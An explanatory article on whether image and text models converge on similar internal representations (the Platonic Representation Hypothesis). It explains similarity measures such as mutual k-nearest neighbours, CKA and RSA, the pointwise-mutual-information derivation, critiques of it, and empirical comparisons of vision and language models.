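# Whether AI models trained on images and on text come to represent the world alike

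## What it means for two models to represent data alike

A neural network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a long list of numbers. What the network can then do depends heavily on which inputs get similar lists and which get very different ones. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks with different objectives, training data and types of input are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. Under this hypothesis, networks trained only on images and networks trained only on text would come to arrange their lists in the same way. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Here images and text correspond to the shadows, and the world that gave rise to them corresponds to the objects.

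Critics mostly accept that image models and text models represent data similarly to some extent. They dispute how similar the representations are, whether they are becoming more similar, and why. Much of the dispute depends on how researchers measure similarity and which data they use.

### Representations, and models with one modality or two

A *representation*, also called an embedding, is a vector (a list of numbers) that a model computes internally for an input. A network has many layers, and each computes a new vector from the previous layer's output, so a single photograph has one representation per layer. Language models compute a vector for every token (a word or a piece of one), so Huh and colleagues averaged these to get one vector per caption. For images, they used the vector at a special summary position that the vision models already have.

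A *modality* is a type of data, such as images, text, audio or video, and a *unimodal* model learns from only one. The usual example for images is DINOv2 (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023), which learns visual features from pictures without labels or captions. For text, it is an ordinary language model such as LLaMA, which learns by predicting the next token.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford et al., 2021) describes CLIP, a model trained from scratch on 400 million images from the internet and the text that accompanied them. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and the two are trained jointly. A batch of N image-text pairs allows N × N possible pairings, of which N are real. A batch of four, for example, has four real pairings and twelve false ones. Training raises the similarity between the image vector and the text vector in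 the real pairings and lowers it in the false ones (*Machine Learning for Brain Disorders*, 2023, chapter on transformers).

After enough training, CLIP's vector for a photograph of a dog lies close to its vector for the words "a photograph of a dog", because CLIP is trained to match images with their captions. Similarity between DINOv2 and LLaMA is harder to explain, because neither model was trained to match the other.

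### Comparing similarities instead of coordinates

We can't compare DINOv2's vector for a photograph with LLaMA's vector for its caption by subtracting one from the other, because the two vectors generally have different numbers of entries. Even if the numbers matched, the seventeenth entry in one would have no particular relation to the seventeenth entry in the other, because training starts from random values and chance determines which feature ends up on which axis.

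This is a problem even between two networks that both process images. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) connected the early layers of one image classifier directly to the later layers of another. The hybrid got more than 99% of its answers wrong, compared with 43% for the intact classifier.

Neuroscientists had met the same obstacle earlier. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, wanted to test computer models against recordings of brain activity, where nobody knows which unit of the model should correspond to which recording channel. A way around it is to stop comparing units. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, did this for neural networks: measure how similar every pair of examples is within one representation,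 do the same within the other, and then compare the two tables of similarities. Such a table is a *kernel*. If f(x) is the vector that a model computes for the input x, the entry for items i and j is the dot product

K(i, j) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩

Rotating all the vectors together changes their coordinates but not the dot products between them, so a comparison based on dot products doesn't depend on the arbitrary choice of axes.

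Kornblith and colleagues argued that a similarity score should ignore only rotations and overall scale. Some older scores also ignore any invertible linear change, including stretching one direction a thousandfold. Such scores generally cannot distinguish between two representations that each have at least as many dimensions as there are examples. This is a problem for image-text comparisons, which commonly use 1,024 examples. The language models that Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) compared in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* have between 1,536 and 5,120 dimensions.

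A vision model's kernel is a table of similarities between images, and a language model's kernel is a table of similarities between sentences, so comparing them requires matching each image to a sentence, such as its caption. If caption i describes image i, then row i of both tables concerns the same thing, and the similarity of images i and j can be compared with the similarity of captions i and j. Neither model sees the other's inputs, and only the experimenter knows which caption belongs to which image.

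*Representational alignment* is the degree to which two models represent the same inputs as similar, in this sense. It is unrelated to aligning AI with human values. *Convergence* is the further claim that this alignment rises as models become larger or more capable. If the alignment between two families of models stayed at the same modest level as the models improved, they would be partly aligned but not converging.

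### Mutual k-nearest neighbours

Most of the evidence for the hypothesis rests on one measure, the *mutual k-nearest-neighbour score*, or mutual kNN. It needs a *gallery*, meaning a set of n image-caption pairs among which to look for neighbours. For each item i, find the k other images whose vectors are most similar to image i, and call that set Aᵢ. Then find the k other captions most similar to caption i, and call that set Bᵢ. Count the items that appear in both sets, divide by k, and average over the gallery:

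mutual kNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k

A score of 1 means every item has the same k neighbours in both models, and a score of 0 means no item has any of the same neighbours in both.

Suppose there are five picture-caption pairs and k = 2. Suppose also that the vision model groups the pictures mainly by setting, and the language model groups the captions mainly by the kind of thing they describe.

| Item | Nearest images | Nearest captions | Share in common |
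|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dog on a lawn | {2, 3} | {2, 5} | 1/2 |
| 2. Cat on a lawn | {1, 3} | {1, 5} | 1/2 |
| 3. Mower on a lawn | {1, 2} | {1, 4} | 1/2 |
| 4. Drill on a workbench | {3, 5} | {3, 5} | 1 |
| 5. Hamster on a workbench | {1, 4} | {1, 2} | 1/2 |

The dog's two neighbours are the cat and the mower in the vision model, and the cat and the hamster in the language model. The models share one of the two, so the dog's score is 1/2. The average score over all five items is 0.6.

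The score of 0.6 in the example is only slightly better than the 0.5 expected by chance. There are n − 1 other items, so if the caption neighbours were drawn at random, each of the k image neighbours would have a probability of k/(n − 1) of being among them. The expected score is therefore also k/(n − 1), as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. With five items and k = 2, this is 2/4, or 0.5. In their main comparison, Huh and colleagues used k = 10 and 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia, so the expected score by chance is 10/1,023, just under 0.01.

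Measured scores are well above chance but far below 1. On the same Wikipedia pairs, Herbst and colleagues found a peak score of 0.143 between the image model DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3-8B. That is more than fourteen times chance, but it means that only between one and two out of ten neighbours coincide on average. Two vision models compared with each other scored 0.538, which is a better reference point for "very similar" than the theoretical maximum.

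The published score for a pair of models is usually the highest found between any two of their layers. Huh and colleagues compared the layers of one model with the layers of the other and kept the maximum, because nobody knows in advance which layers might match. This search inflates some scores, more so for deeper models.

Mutual kNN also ignores the order of the k neighbours, their distances, and everything outside the neighbourhood. Two models could score perfectly even if one places dogs closer to drills and the other places them closer to hamsters, as long as each dog's k nearest neighbours are all dogs. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) orders the possible criteria for calling two representations alike and puts mutual kNN near the bottom.

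### CKA and RSA

Two other scores use all the pairwise similarities. *Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, is the one that Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks. Write the n vectors of one model as the rows of a matrix X and those of the other as the rows of Y, and subtract the average vector from each. In its simplest version,

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. This amounts to writing out each kernel as one enormous vector and taking the cosine of the angle between the two, so it equals 1 when the kernels match up to scale. Large entries weigh most in such a calculation, and the large entries come from the few main directions along which a representation varies. Two models that agree on those directions can get a high CKA while differing in finer detail.

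*Representational similarity analysis*, or RSA, comes from the neuroscience work. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe its starting point as a matrix of distances between the responses to a set of stimuli, which records the distinctions that a representation emphasises and those it plays down. List the distances for all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of items in one model as d_X, list them in the same order for the other model as d_Y, and compute

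RSA = Spearman correlation of d_X and d_Y

Because the Spearman correlation uses only ranks, the RSA score is high when the pairs have roughly the same order in both models, from most to least alike, whatever the actual distances.

A gallery of 1,024 items contains 523,776 pairs. CKA and RSA use all of them, whereas mutual kNN with k = 10 uses at most 10,240 in each model, all between close neighbours. Huh and colleagues preferred to compare only close neighbours because the exact similarity of two unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter much. They also report that they tried CKA first and saw only a very weak trend, even among models of the same modality. Their reason is fair, but they settled on the measure their case rests on after another had shown little, which is why later researchers have paid so much attention to the choice.

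### What the pairs are for, and what two datasets can share

Researchers use paired data in three ways. CLIP is trained on pairs, so they shape its representations. Other work leaves two models unchanged and uses a small set of pairs to learn a map from one model's vector space to the other's. Huh and colleagues cite work in which a single linear layer of this kind was enough to connect a vision model to a language model for captioning and answering questions about pictures. Mutual kNN uses pairs only to measure how similar two models' representations are, and changes neither the models nor their vectors. Two models can therefore have learned "without paired data" even though researchers use pairs to compare them. A successful fitted map is also weaker evidence of similarity than it may look, because some of the correspondence could come from the fitting.

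"Shared training data" is equally ambiguous. Two training sets may contain the *same items*, as when a photograph is in the vision model's data and its caption, from the same web page, is in the language model's. They may have no items in common but come from the *same kind of source*, such as two separate crawls of the web, which both lean towards what people like to photograph and write about. Or they may overlap only in *subject matter*, as when both include dogs, cars and kitchens but were gathered independently and from different places.

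The training data of two models can overlap in individual items, source or subject matter. Deleting every matching item leaves the source unchanged, and even if the source is changed too, one model may still train on pictures of dogs and the other on text about dogs. The objection that "it is only the shared data" has real force if it means shared items or a shared source. If it means shared subject matter, it comes close to restating the claim that both models reflect the same world. The hypothesis presupposes this last kind of overlap, since Huh and colleagues say that two models cannot converge if they have access to fundamentally different information.

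### Earlier studies within one modality

Researchers asked whether models represent data alike before they compared image models with text models. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers with the same design on the same images, changing only the random starting values. All four reached almost the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%. The researchers then matched individual units across networks by how closely their activity correlated. Some units had nearly perfect counterparts, with correlations close to 1, but others had no good counterpart, with correlations as low as about 0.3. The networks therefore shared a core set of features, but not all of them, even though they had trained on the same images.

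Lenc and Vedaldi joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, and the hybrid's error was over 99%. Fitting a linear layer between the two parts brought the error down to near the original 43% for most layers. The result also depended on the training images. When both parts had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, joining them at the fifth layer, the deepest tested, gave 50% error. The same join gave 65% when the early layers had been trained on Places, a collection of scenes, and 52% when they had been trained on a mixture of both collections. For joins at the first layer, the choice of training images made no difference.

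Huh and colleagues cite this study as a sign that different image datasets lead to similar representations. That is right for early layers, but later layers fit together less well when the models were trained on different images. Herbst and colleagues find that image and text models agree mainly in these later layers.

### Competing explanations

Huh and colleagues argue that convergence should happen because images and text are two projections of the same underlying events, so a good enough model of either ends up modelling the events. At least three less ambitious explanations could also account for the scores.

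Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that image and text models sort the world into the same broad categories but arrange the items within each category differently. Gröger and colleagues attribute much of the reported convergence to the measurements, because some similarity scores rise with model size even when the representations have nothing in common. The remaining explanation is that the models look alike because their training data are alike.

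All three could be partly true, but they lead to different predictions. If the agreement is only coarse, it should fade when the gallery contains many near-identical items. If a score is an artefact of size, it should persist when researchers shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images. If shared data cause the agreement, it should be weaker between models whose training sets have less in common. The last prediction is the most expensive to check because it generally requires training new models.

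## Why images and text might lead to the same representation

Dogs and leashes appear together in photographs, and the words "dog" and "leash" appear together in sentences, because people walk dogs on leashes. If image and text models both give similar vectors to things that tend to occur together, they should arrange dogs, leashes and everything else in similar ways. Huh and colleagues give a short derivation of this idea that is exact in an idealised world, but how much of it applies to real images and captions is disputed.

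### A world observed one-to-one

The idealised world is a sequence of discrete events. A fixed one-to-one function maps each event to an image, and another maps it to text. The same event therefore always produces the same image and the same text, and two different events never produce the same image or the same text.

A model then learns from pairs of observations within its own modality. A *positive pair* is two observations that occurred close together in time, and a *negative pair* is two observations drawn independently. The model has to tell the two kinds apart using only the dot product of the vectors it assigns to the observations. CLIP also uses this method, called *contrastive learning*, but it pairs images with text.

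Suppose the world has just two events, A and B, which are equally common. For two nearby moments, the probability of (A, A) is 0.4, of (A, B) 0.1, of (B, A) 0.1 and of (B, B) 0.4. For two independent draws, each combination has probability 0.25. Among 100 positive and 100 negative pairs, the model will therefore meet (A, A) about 40 times as a positive and 25 times as a negative, which makes the odds that an (A, A) pair is positive 40/25, or 1.6. For (A, B) the odds are 10/25, or 0.4. The logarithm of this ratio is the *pointwise mutual information*, or PMI:

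PMI(a, b) = ln [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

It is positive for things that occur together more often than chance and negative for things that occur together less often. Here PMI(A, A) = ln 1.6 ≈ 0.47 and PMI(A, B) = ln 0.4 ≈ −0.92. The best possible dot product for telling positive from negative pairs is the log odds, so a perfectly trained model satisfies

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = PMI(a, b) + c

for some constant c. The constant matters. Two vectors whose dot products with themselves are 0.47 cannot have a dot product of −0.92 with each other, since the lowest possible value is −0.47. Adding about 0.22 to every entry changes the targets to 0.69 and −0.69, and two one-number "vectors", +0.83 for A and −0.83 for B, then fit exactly.

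In larger worlds there may be no constant that works. Huh and colleagues prove that one exists if each event follows itself often enough, as it would if the world changed slowly or the observer sampled it quickly. Their proof also assumes that no two different events occur together more often than chance, which rules out pairs like dogs and leashes that often appear together. An exact fit may exist even when these assumptions fail, but they don't show that real data meet any condition that would guarantee one.

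The last step uses the one-to-one assumption. If A always produces the same photograph and the same sentence, and so does B, the photographs occur together exactly as often as the sentences do. PMI is then the same in both modalities:

⟨f_img(a), f_img(b)⟩ − c_img = PMI(a, b) = ⟨f_text(a), f_text(b)⟩ − c_text

The two kernels are therefore equal up to a constant, even though neither model was trained on the other's data. On their project page, Huh and colleagues give the example that the words "red" and "orange" should be as similar to each other as patches of the two colours are, because both similarities reflect how often the underlying events occur together.

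### When one caption covers two images

The same page includes the caveat that the word "apple" does not tell a reader whether the apple is red or green. To see how this affects the derivation, suppose event B is a bus and event A is split into a red apple and a green apple, both captioned "an apple". Suppose also that the old probability of 0.4 for A occurring with A is split into 0.15 for red with red, 0.15 for green with green, and 0.05 for the two colours together in each order. Each apple occurs with the bus with probability 0.05 in each order. The caption statistics have not changed, but the image statistics now distinguish three events.

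| Pair | PMI from images | PMI from captions |
|---|---|---|
| Red apple and red apple | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Red apple and green apple | −0.22 | 0.47 |
| Red apple and bus | −0.92 | −0.92 |
| Bus and bus | 0.47 | 0.47 |

No constant can make the two columns equal, because the bottom two rows already match and the top two don't. The columns differ only on the distinction that the captions omit. The red apple is still closer to the green apple than to the bus in both images and text, so a nearest-neighbour comparison would show agreement.

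That depends on the numbers, though. If a red apple and a green apple occurred together with a probability of only 0.02 in each order, and two apples of the same colour with a probability of 0.18 for each colour, the PMI between red and green apples in images would be −1.14. The red apple's nearest neighbour would then be the bus among images and the green apple among captions. Omitted detail can therefore change which items are nearest to each other, as well as their exact similarities.

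Information can also be missing from the image. Huh and colleagues give the example of the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to convey in a photograph. They acknowledge that their argument strictly holds only when observation is one-to-one, not when it is lossy or random. Instead of equality, they conjecture that the less informative representation will align with the more informative one only up to a limit set by the mutual information between the two inputs and by the capacity of each model.

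*Mutual information* measures how much one input reveals about the other. In the apple world, an image carries 1.5 bits and its caption carries 1 bit, all of which is also in the image, so half a bit of the image has no counterpart in the text. Huh and colleagues don't give a formula for converting this shortfall into a similarity score, and they leave open whether the cap matters in practice. They note that CLIP, whose training rewards only what images and captions share, does well on many purely visual tasks. A preliminary test with more detailed captions gave higher alignment, consistent with the conjecture. Koepke and colleagues find that mutual kNN falls whenever several captions fit one image, whether or not the models' representations really differ, so a low score is poor evidence of a cap.

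### Colours in pixels and in words

Huh and colleagues checked the derivation on real data in one case, colour. For images, they sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels at most four pixels apart in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and calculated the PMI of every pair of colours. They converted each PMI into a distance, with higher PMI giving a shorter distance, and looked for the three-dimensional arrangement of points that best matched these distances.

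The text experiment used 20 colour words, each in three simple sentences such as "This color is red". The vectors came from two language models, RoBERTa, which learns by filling in missing words, and SimCSE, which learns contrastively. The text layouts and the pixel layout all roughly matched CIELAB, a colour space designed so that equal distances look like equal differences to people. Abdou and colleagues had already reported in 2021 that language models reproduce human colour similarities, and that larger models do so more closely.

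This is a striking result for models that have never processed an image, but it only partly supports the derivation. The researchers computed PMI for images directly from pixel counts, without training a network, so the study shows that the statistics contain the colour layout but not whether a vision model would learn it. They also compared the layouts by eye, after rotating, flipping and rescaling them to fit CIELAB. Colour is an unusually favourable subject too, because each colour word corresponds fairly well to one region of colour space, while few captions correspond so closely to one image.

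### Why models might become more alike as they improve

The derivation describes perfectly trained models. To explain why real models should approach that point as they grow, Huh and colleagues propose three pressures.

- **Many tasks.** Fewer representations can support a thousand tasks than can support ten. A model that has to do more therefore has fewer options, and two such models are more likely to end up with the same one. Predicting the next word on the whole internet amounts to a great many tasks.
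- **Capacity.** If a best representation exists, a larger model is more likely to be able to express it, and so two large models are more likely to meet there than two small ones.
- **Simplicity.** A large model could fit its data in many complicated ways, but deep networks tend to find simple fits, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency gets stronger with size.

They argue for all three pressures mostly from earlier work and diagrams. Their own measurements show that more capable models are more alike, which all three pressures would predict, but no experiment varies one pressure while holding the other two fixed. Comparing existing models cannot easily separate the pressures, because larger models have usually also trained on more data and can do more tasks. The capacity argument also assumes that image training and text training have the same best representation, which is the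 point in dispute. If their best representations differed, two large models would become more different as each approached its own.

Ramidi and Scharp (2026) also object, in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, that the three pressures explain why shared structure might increase, but not why images and text share any structure in the first place. To explain that, Huh and colleagues need the derivation, which relies on the one-to-one assumption.

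In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) also prove that deep linear networks, which are stacks of matrix multiplications, can align perfectly without any of the three pressures. They train two networks of different depths and widths on two versions of the same data, where one version is a reversible linear re-encoding of the other. Most solutions that fit the data perfectly give the two networks different representations. But stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a network using small random batches, and the resulting noise favours the kind of solution in which every layer of both networks has the same representation, up to rotation and scale. All the competing solutions compute the same function, so neither capacity nor simplicity can explain why training favours this kind.

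According to Ziyin and Chuang, perfect alignment breaks down if training includes weight decay (a common technique that keeps a network's weights small), if each network's data contain features missing from the other's, or if the two networks have to predict differently transformed targets. DINOv2 and LLaMA differ in both their data and their targets, so the proof does not cover them. It does show that two models can develop aligned representations because of how they were trained, even when the difficulty of the task does not push them to.

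### Which inputs a model learns to treat as alike

A more recent theorem, from Balestriero and LeCun's *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), concerns joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). These networks learn to give similar vectors to the two members of each positive pair, while a second term in the training objective prevents all the vectors from becoming identical. An image network and a text network trained this way learn the same representation up to rotation if the positive pairs in each modality connect the same states of the world equally often and the best solution is unique up to rotation. The reasoning resembles Huh and colleagues' because both networks are solving the same problem in different forms.

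Balestriero and LeCun also cover the case in which the pairs differ between the two modalities. Their bound on the misalignment grows with the difference between the modalities' tables of paired states. The bound is tighter for the main directions of variation when these are clearly separated from the rest, so broad distinctions may match across modalities while finer ones don't.

They also partly relax the one-to-one assumption by letting each observation carry details of its own, such as a caption's wording or a photograph's camera angle. If a positive pair consists of two people's captions for one scene, the wording differs within the pair and the best solution leaves it out. If the pair consists of two fragments of one caption, the fragments share the wording, and the network may use up some of its dimensions encoding it. Nothing in an image corresponds to those dimensions. Balestriero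 and LeCun suggest that language models have the same problem, since these models learn to connect the beginning of a document with its continuation.

Balestriero and LeCun's experiments fit this prediction. They trained the same text network in three ways on captions of 29,000 photographs and compared each version with a separately trained image network. Mutual kNN was 0.062 when the text network was trained on pairs of different captions of the same photograph, 0.047 when it was trained on pairs of fragments from the same caption, and 0.042 when it was trained to predict the next word. Chance would give 0.01. All three scores are low, and the best method relies on knowing which captions describe the same photograph, which ordinary language models are not told. As Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge, choosing the caption pairs this way therefore gives the text network some information about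 how images and text correspond.

*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) considers data that match only in part. It treats a sentence as generated by a hierarchy, with abstract content at the top and particular words at the bottom. Doshi and colleagues generated pairs of artificial languages that shared only the upper levels, then trained a separate network on each language. The networks became similar in their middle layers, where the theory places the abstract content, and less similar near the input and output. The fewer levels the languages shared, the weaker the similarity. Images and captions might likewise share only the upper levels, but the paper tested only languages and leaves that extension as a suggestion.

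### Objects, attributes and noise

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, doubt that PMI explains the agreement at all. They have four objections:

1. The PMI table may differ between datasets and between modalities.
2. The table covers billions of items, whereas the vectors have at most a few thousand dimensions. Dot products can reproduce such a table only if it has a very simple structure, and they know of no evidence that it does.
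3. Models such as CLIP adjust a scaling factor during training, and this changes which solution is best.
4. The derivation concerns contrastive learners, and it is unclear what PMI has to do with language models or with image models of other kinds.

The last objection is the most serious here because the central comparison is between vision models such as DINOv2 and language models that predict the next word. Huh and colleagues cite work suggesting that predictive models also learn which things occur together. But Balestriero and LeCun show that next-word prediction determines a model's vectors at best up to an invertible linear map. Such a map can change the kernel, so two perfectly trained language models could differ in which sentences they represent as similar.

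Bangachev and colleagues start instead from the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that a vector is approximately a weighted sum of vectors for individual attributes. They write the representation of an object X as

f(X) = A · (Z(X) ⊙ M) + η

Z(X) is a list of zeros and ones recording which attributes the object has, and it is the same for every model. M lists the weight a particular model gives to each attribute, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The columns of A are the model's vectors for the attributes, and η is error. Z(X) is the *signal*, differences between models in A and M are the *bias*, and η is the *noise*.

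Suppose a model represents a dog as an animal that is furry and can bark, a cat as an animal that is furry and can purr, and a lawnmower by three other attributes. If the attribute vectors are at right angles and all the weights equal 1/√3, the dot product is 2/3 for the dog and the cat, and 0 for the dog and the mower. Another model might give much more weight to fur, which would change the 2/3, but the cat would still be closer to the dog than the mower is. Bangachev and colleagues prove more generally that when bias and noise are small, an object's near neighbours are roughly the objects that share enough attributes with it, though the exact distances can vary from model to model. This would explain why agreement between models is higher when measured by mutual kNN than by CKA.

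To look for such attributes, they used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that learn to rebuild each vector from a small number of features in a dictionary. They trained these on 30 representations from language, text-embedding, image and image-text models. Each dictionary had 16,384 features, with between 32 and 128 active at once. On COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, the sparse features usually had higher mutual kNN scores than the original vectors, especially across modalities. The exceptions were weak and mostly between models of the same modality. The researchers also paired features across models and found correlations thousands of standard deviations above those for shuffled items.

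One would expect these results if models share a set of attributes, but the results don't establish that the attributes are universal. A sparse autoencoder is trained to find sparse features whether or not the network uses them, and Bangachev and colleagues note that the features it finds are not unique. They also discarded very common and very rare features, and either step could have removed noise without revealing the units the model actually uses.

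To correct for bias, the researchers subtracted each model's average vector and rescaled the results, which raised the alignment of every pair of models. To study noise, they used single English words, whose frequency is easy to measure. Language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common words than about rare ones. As words became rarer, alignment fell roughly in line with 1/√frequency, which is how the error of an average shrinks as a sample grows. The trend held when they kept only words that every model processes as a single token, and when they analyzed nouns, verbs and adjectives separately.

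This is good evidence that a lack of data makes models disagree, but it comes entirely from text, so it only suggests that an image model and a language model would also disagree most about rare things. In a regression over all 435 pairs of representations, alignment was higher when the model with less training data had seen more text or more images. More data could explain some of the trend that Huh and colleagues attribute to capability.

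The attribute model also has a version of the one-to-one problem. Z depends only on the object, but an image-text comparison gives one model a photograph and the other a caption. If the caption is just "an apple", then "red" is marked 1 in the photograph's list of attributes and 0 in the caption's. This is less of a problem than it would be for a theory that required the lists to be identical, because they can still overlap in most places, but the theory does not explain how much overlap to expect.

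### Is the shared structure "Platonic"?

Ramidi and Scharp accept that models trained on text, images, sound and brain recordings share structure, but object to the conclusion Huh and colleagues draw from it. They separate five claims about this common structure. They defend the claim that it exists and reject the claim that it represents the fundamental structure of reality. They take no position on whether it is growing, whether it represents the world accurately, or whether its accuracy is growing.

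One of their arguments uses the word "dragon", which has much the same neighbours in English as in Portuguese, including the words for "serpent" and "monster". Pictures of dragons also lie near pictures of serpents and monsters. This agreement can't come from real dragons, since there are none. Other words, such as "hot", describe how things feel to people. The same lukewarm bowl of water feels cold to a hand that has been in warm water and hot to one that has been in cold water.

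They also borrow Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", which applies to things that are green and observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed before it. This definition sounds artificial, but someone who started with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need the same kind of definition for "green". Models could all use categories like "green" even if those categories aren't fundamental.

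Ramidi and Scharp's own explanation is that people experience some things together and then make texts, photographs and recordings in which those things also appear together. The common structure therefore reflects the world as people experience it. Cameras record the wavelengths that human eyes can see, usually from human height, and people write about what interests them.

These arguments are effective against the claim about fundamental reality, but Huh and colleagues may not depend on it much. They allow an "event" to be any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning. On that reading, a drawing of a dragon and the word "dragon" can belong to one event, and the derivation still holds. The models would then converge on a statistical summary of what people photograph, draw and write about, which is very close to Ramidi and Scharp's position. The remaining disagreement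 is whether data from a source other than human experience would lead to the same structure.

### What each account predicts about training data

The accounts differ on what two training sets must have in common for models trained on them to agree. The table compares three of these accounts with the simpler explanation that models agree because their training sets contain matching items. Most entries are inferred from the proposed mechanisms, since few researchers state predictions for all three cases.

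| Explanation | Matching items in both sets | No matching items, same subject matter | Unrelated subject matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMI (Huh and colleagues) | Agreement | Equal agreement, if the same things occur together equally often | No reason to agree |
| Attributes (Bangachev and colleagues) | Agreement | Agreement, but weaker for things that are rare in either set | Little, except through attributes found in both sets |
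| Human experience (Ramidi and Scharp) | Agreement | Agreement, if both sets reflect human experience | Only as far as both sets reflect the same patterns of experience |
| Matching items only | Agreement | Little or none | None |

Deleting the matching items would test the last explanation against the other three, but it would not distinguish among those three. To do that, researchers would have to change what the data contain, for example by training an image model on pictures in which dogs usually appear beside buses, and a language model on ordinary text. If PMI matters more, the image model should place dogs closer to buses and the alignment should fall. If attributes matter more, dogs should stay near cats, because the two still share most of their attributes. Balestriero and LeCun's bound is compatible with a fall in alignment here but does not predict one, since it limits only how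 bad the misalignment can get.

To find out whether human experience is essential, researchers would need data that people did not select. Ramidi and Scharp propose simulated worlds, where the experimenter knows the underlying structure and can generate images, sounds and descriptions from it. They also propose comparisons with recordings from other species.

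## What measurements on existing vision and language models show

Most of the evidence comes from existing models. Researchers run the same image-caption pairs through dozens of them and compare how similar their representations are. But they can't control how the models differ, so a stronger language model may align better with vision models because of its size, training data or training method.

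### The original comparison

Huh and colleagues took the Wikipedia pairs for their main comparison from a dataset called WIT. They used mutual kNN to compare several families of vision models with 19 language models, ranging from a version of BLOOMZ with 560 million parameters to Llama 3 with 70 billion.

They rated each language model by how well it predicted 4 million tokens of web text. The rating is 1 minus the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte. A model needs fewer bits, and so rates higher, when it gives high probability to the words that actually come next.

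Alignment rose roughly linearly with this rating, and better vision models also aligned better with the language models. But the highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences.

CLIP's image encoder aligned more closely with the language models than the vision-only models did, which is unsurprising because CLIP was trained on captions. Further training on ImageNet classification reduced its alignment. Balestriero and LeCun found a similar advantage for CLIP with newer language models. Qwen2.5-72B had an alignment score of 0.210 with a large CLIP image encoder and 0.154 with DINOv2. That CLIP encoder is also much bigger than the version of DINOv2 they used, so captions may not explain the whole difference.

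Huh and colleagues saw a similar trend within vision. They grouped 78 vision models by how many standard visual tasks each did well, then measured alignment within each group. The most competent models were much alike, while the weak ones varied more.

At about the same time, *Do Vision and Language Encoders Represent the World Similarly?* (Maniparambil, Akshulakov and colleagues, 2024) used CKA to compare models on 5,000 image-caption pairs from COCO. DINOv2 and the sentence encoder All-Roberta-large-v1 scored 0.72, and some pairs of separately trained models scored about as high as CLIP's image and text encoders, which were trained together. The 0.72 fell to 0.46 when 20% of the images were given the wrong captions and to 0.01 when all the captions were shuffled, so the original score depended on matching each image with its own caption.

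The scores of 0.72 and 0.16 don't contradict each other, because the measures, captions and text models all differ. Two models can have a high CKA even if most of their nearest neighbours differ. Maniparambil and colleagues also used only sentence encoders, which have had extra training to give related sentences similar vectors. They left out GPT-style models because it isn't obvious how to get a single vector for a sentence from them.

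Sentence encoders may also have an advantage on captions they were trained on. On 5,000 COCO pairs, Balestriero and LeCun measured a mutual kNN of 0.156 between DINOv2 and the sentence encoder all-mpnet-base-v2, compared with 0.108 between DINOv2 and Qwen2.5-72B. On WIT, Qwen scored higher, with 0.154 to the sentence encoder's 0.118. The sentence encoder's training data included COCO captions, which could explain its lead on COCO.

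### Editing the images and captions

Two models could agree about a set of pictures for superficial reasons, such as colour or the length of the captions. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (He, Trott and Khosla, 2025) tested this by editing 1,000 COCO images and their captions and checking which edits weakened the agreement.

Their main measure used a linear map rather than mutual kNN. They fitted the map from one model's vectors to the other's on four fifths of the items, used it to predict the vectors of the remaining fifth, and correlated the predictions with the actual vectors. They did this from text to images and from images to text. The table gives the results for eight pairings of DINOv2 with BLOOM and OpenLLaMA language models.

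| Edit | Predicting images from captions | Predicting captions from images |
|---|---|---|
| Image in greyscale | No significant change | No significant change |
| Image rotated by 15 degrees | No significant change | Small rise |
| Only foreground objects kept | Fall | Fall |
| Only background kept | Larger fall | Larger fall |
| Only nouns kept in caption | No fall | Moderate fall |
| Only nouns and verbs kept | No fall | Moderate fall |
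| Caption words scrambled | No fall | Largest fall among the caption edits |

The image edits suggest that the match depends more on what is in the picture than on its colours or exact orientation. But a photograph with its background blanked out is unlike anything in a vision model's training data, so some of the drop in the match could come from a generally worse image vector rather than from the loss of the content that the caption describes.

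The results in the table support a weaker claim than the one He and colleagues draw from the caption edits, that the shared code is "truly semantic". A scrambled caption predicts the image vector about as well as the intact one, so what these language models share with DINOv2 seems to depend mostly on which things the caption mentions, and little on how the sentence relates them. If so, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would predict the image vector equally well. The drop when predicting the caption vector from the image is also less informative than it looks, because scrambling changes the caption vector being predicted. Part of that vector may now reflect the odd word order, which no image could predict.

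By contrast, with three other families of language models (Qwen, Phi-3 and SmolLM), every caption edit lowered the score in both directions, so word order contributes to the match for some models. Converting the images to greyscale also lowered the score by a small but significant amount. He and colleagues suggest that these models are more sensitive to colour words in the captions.

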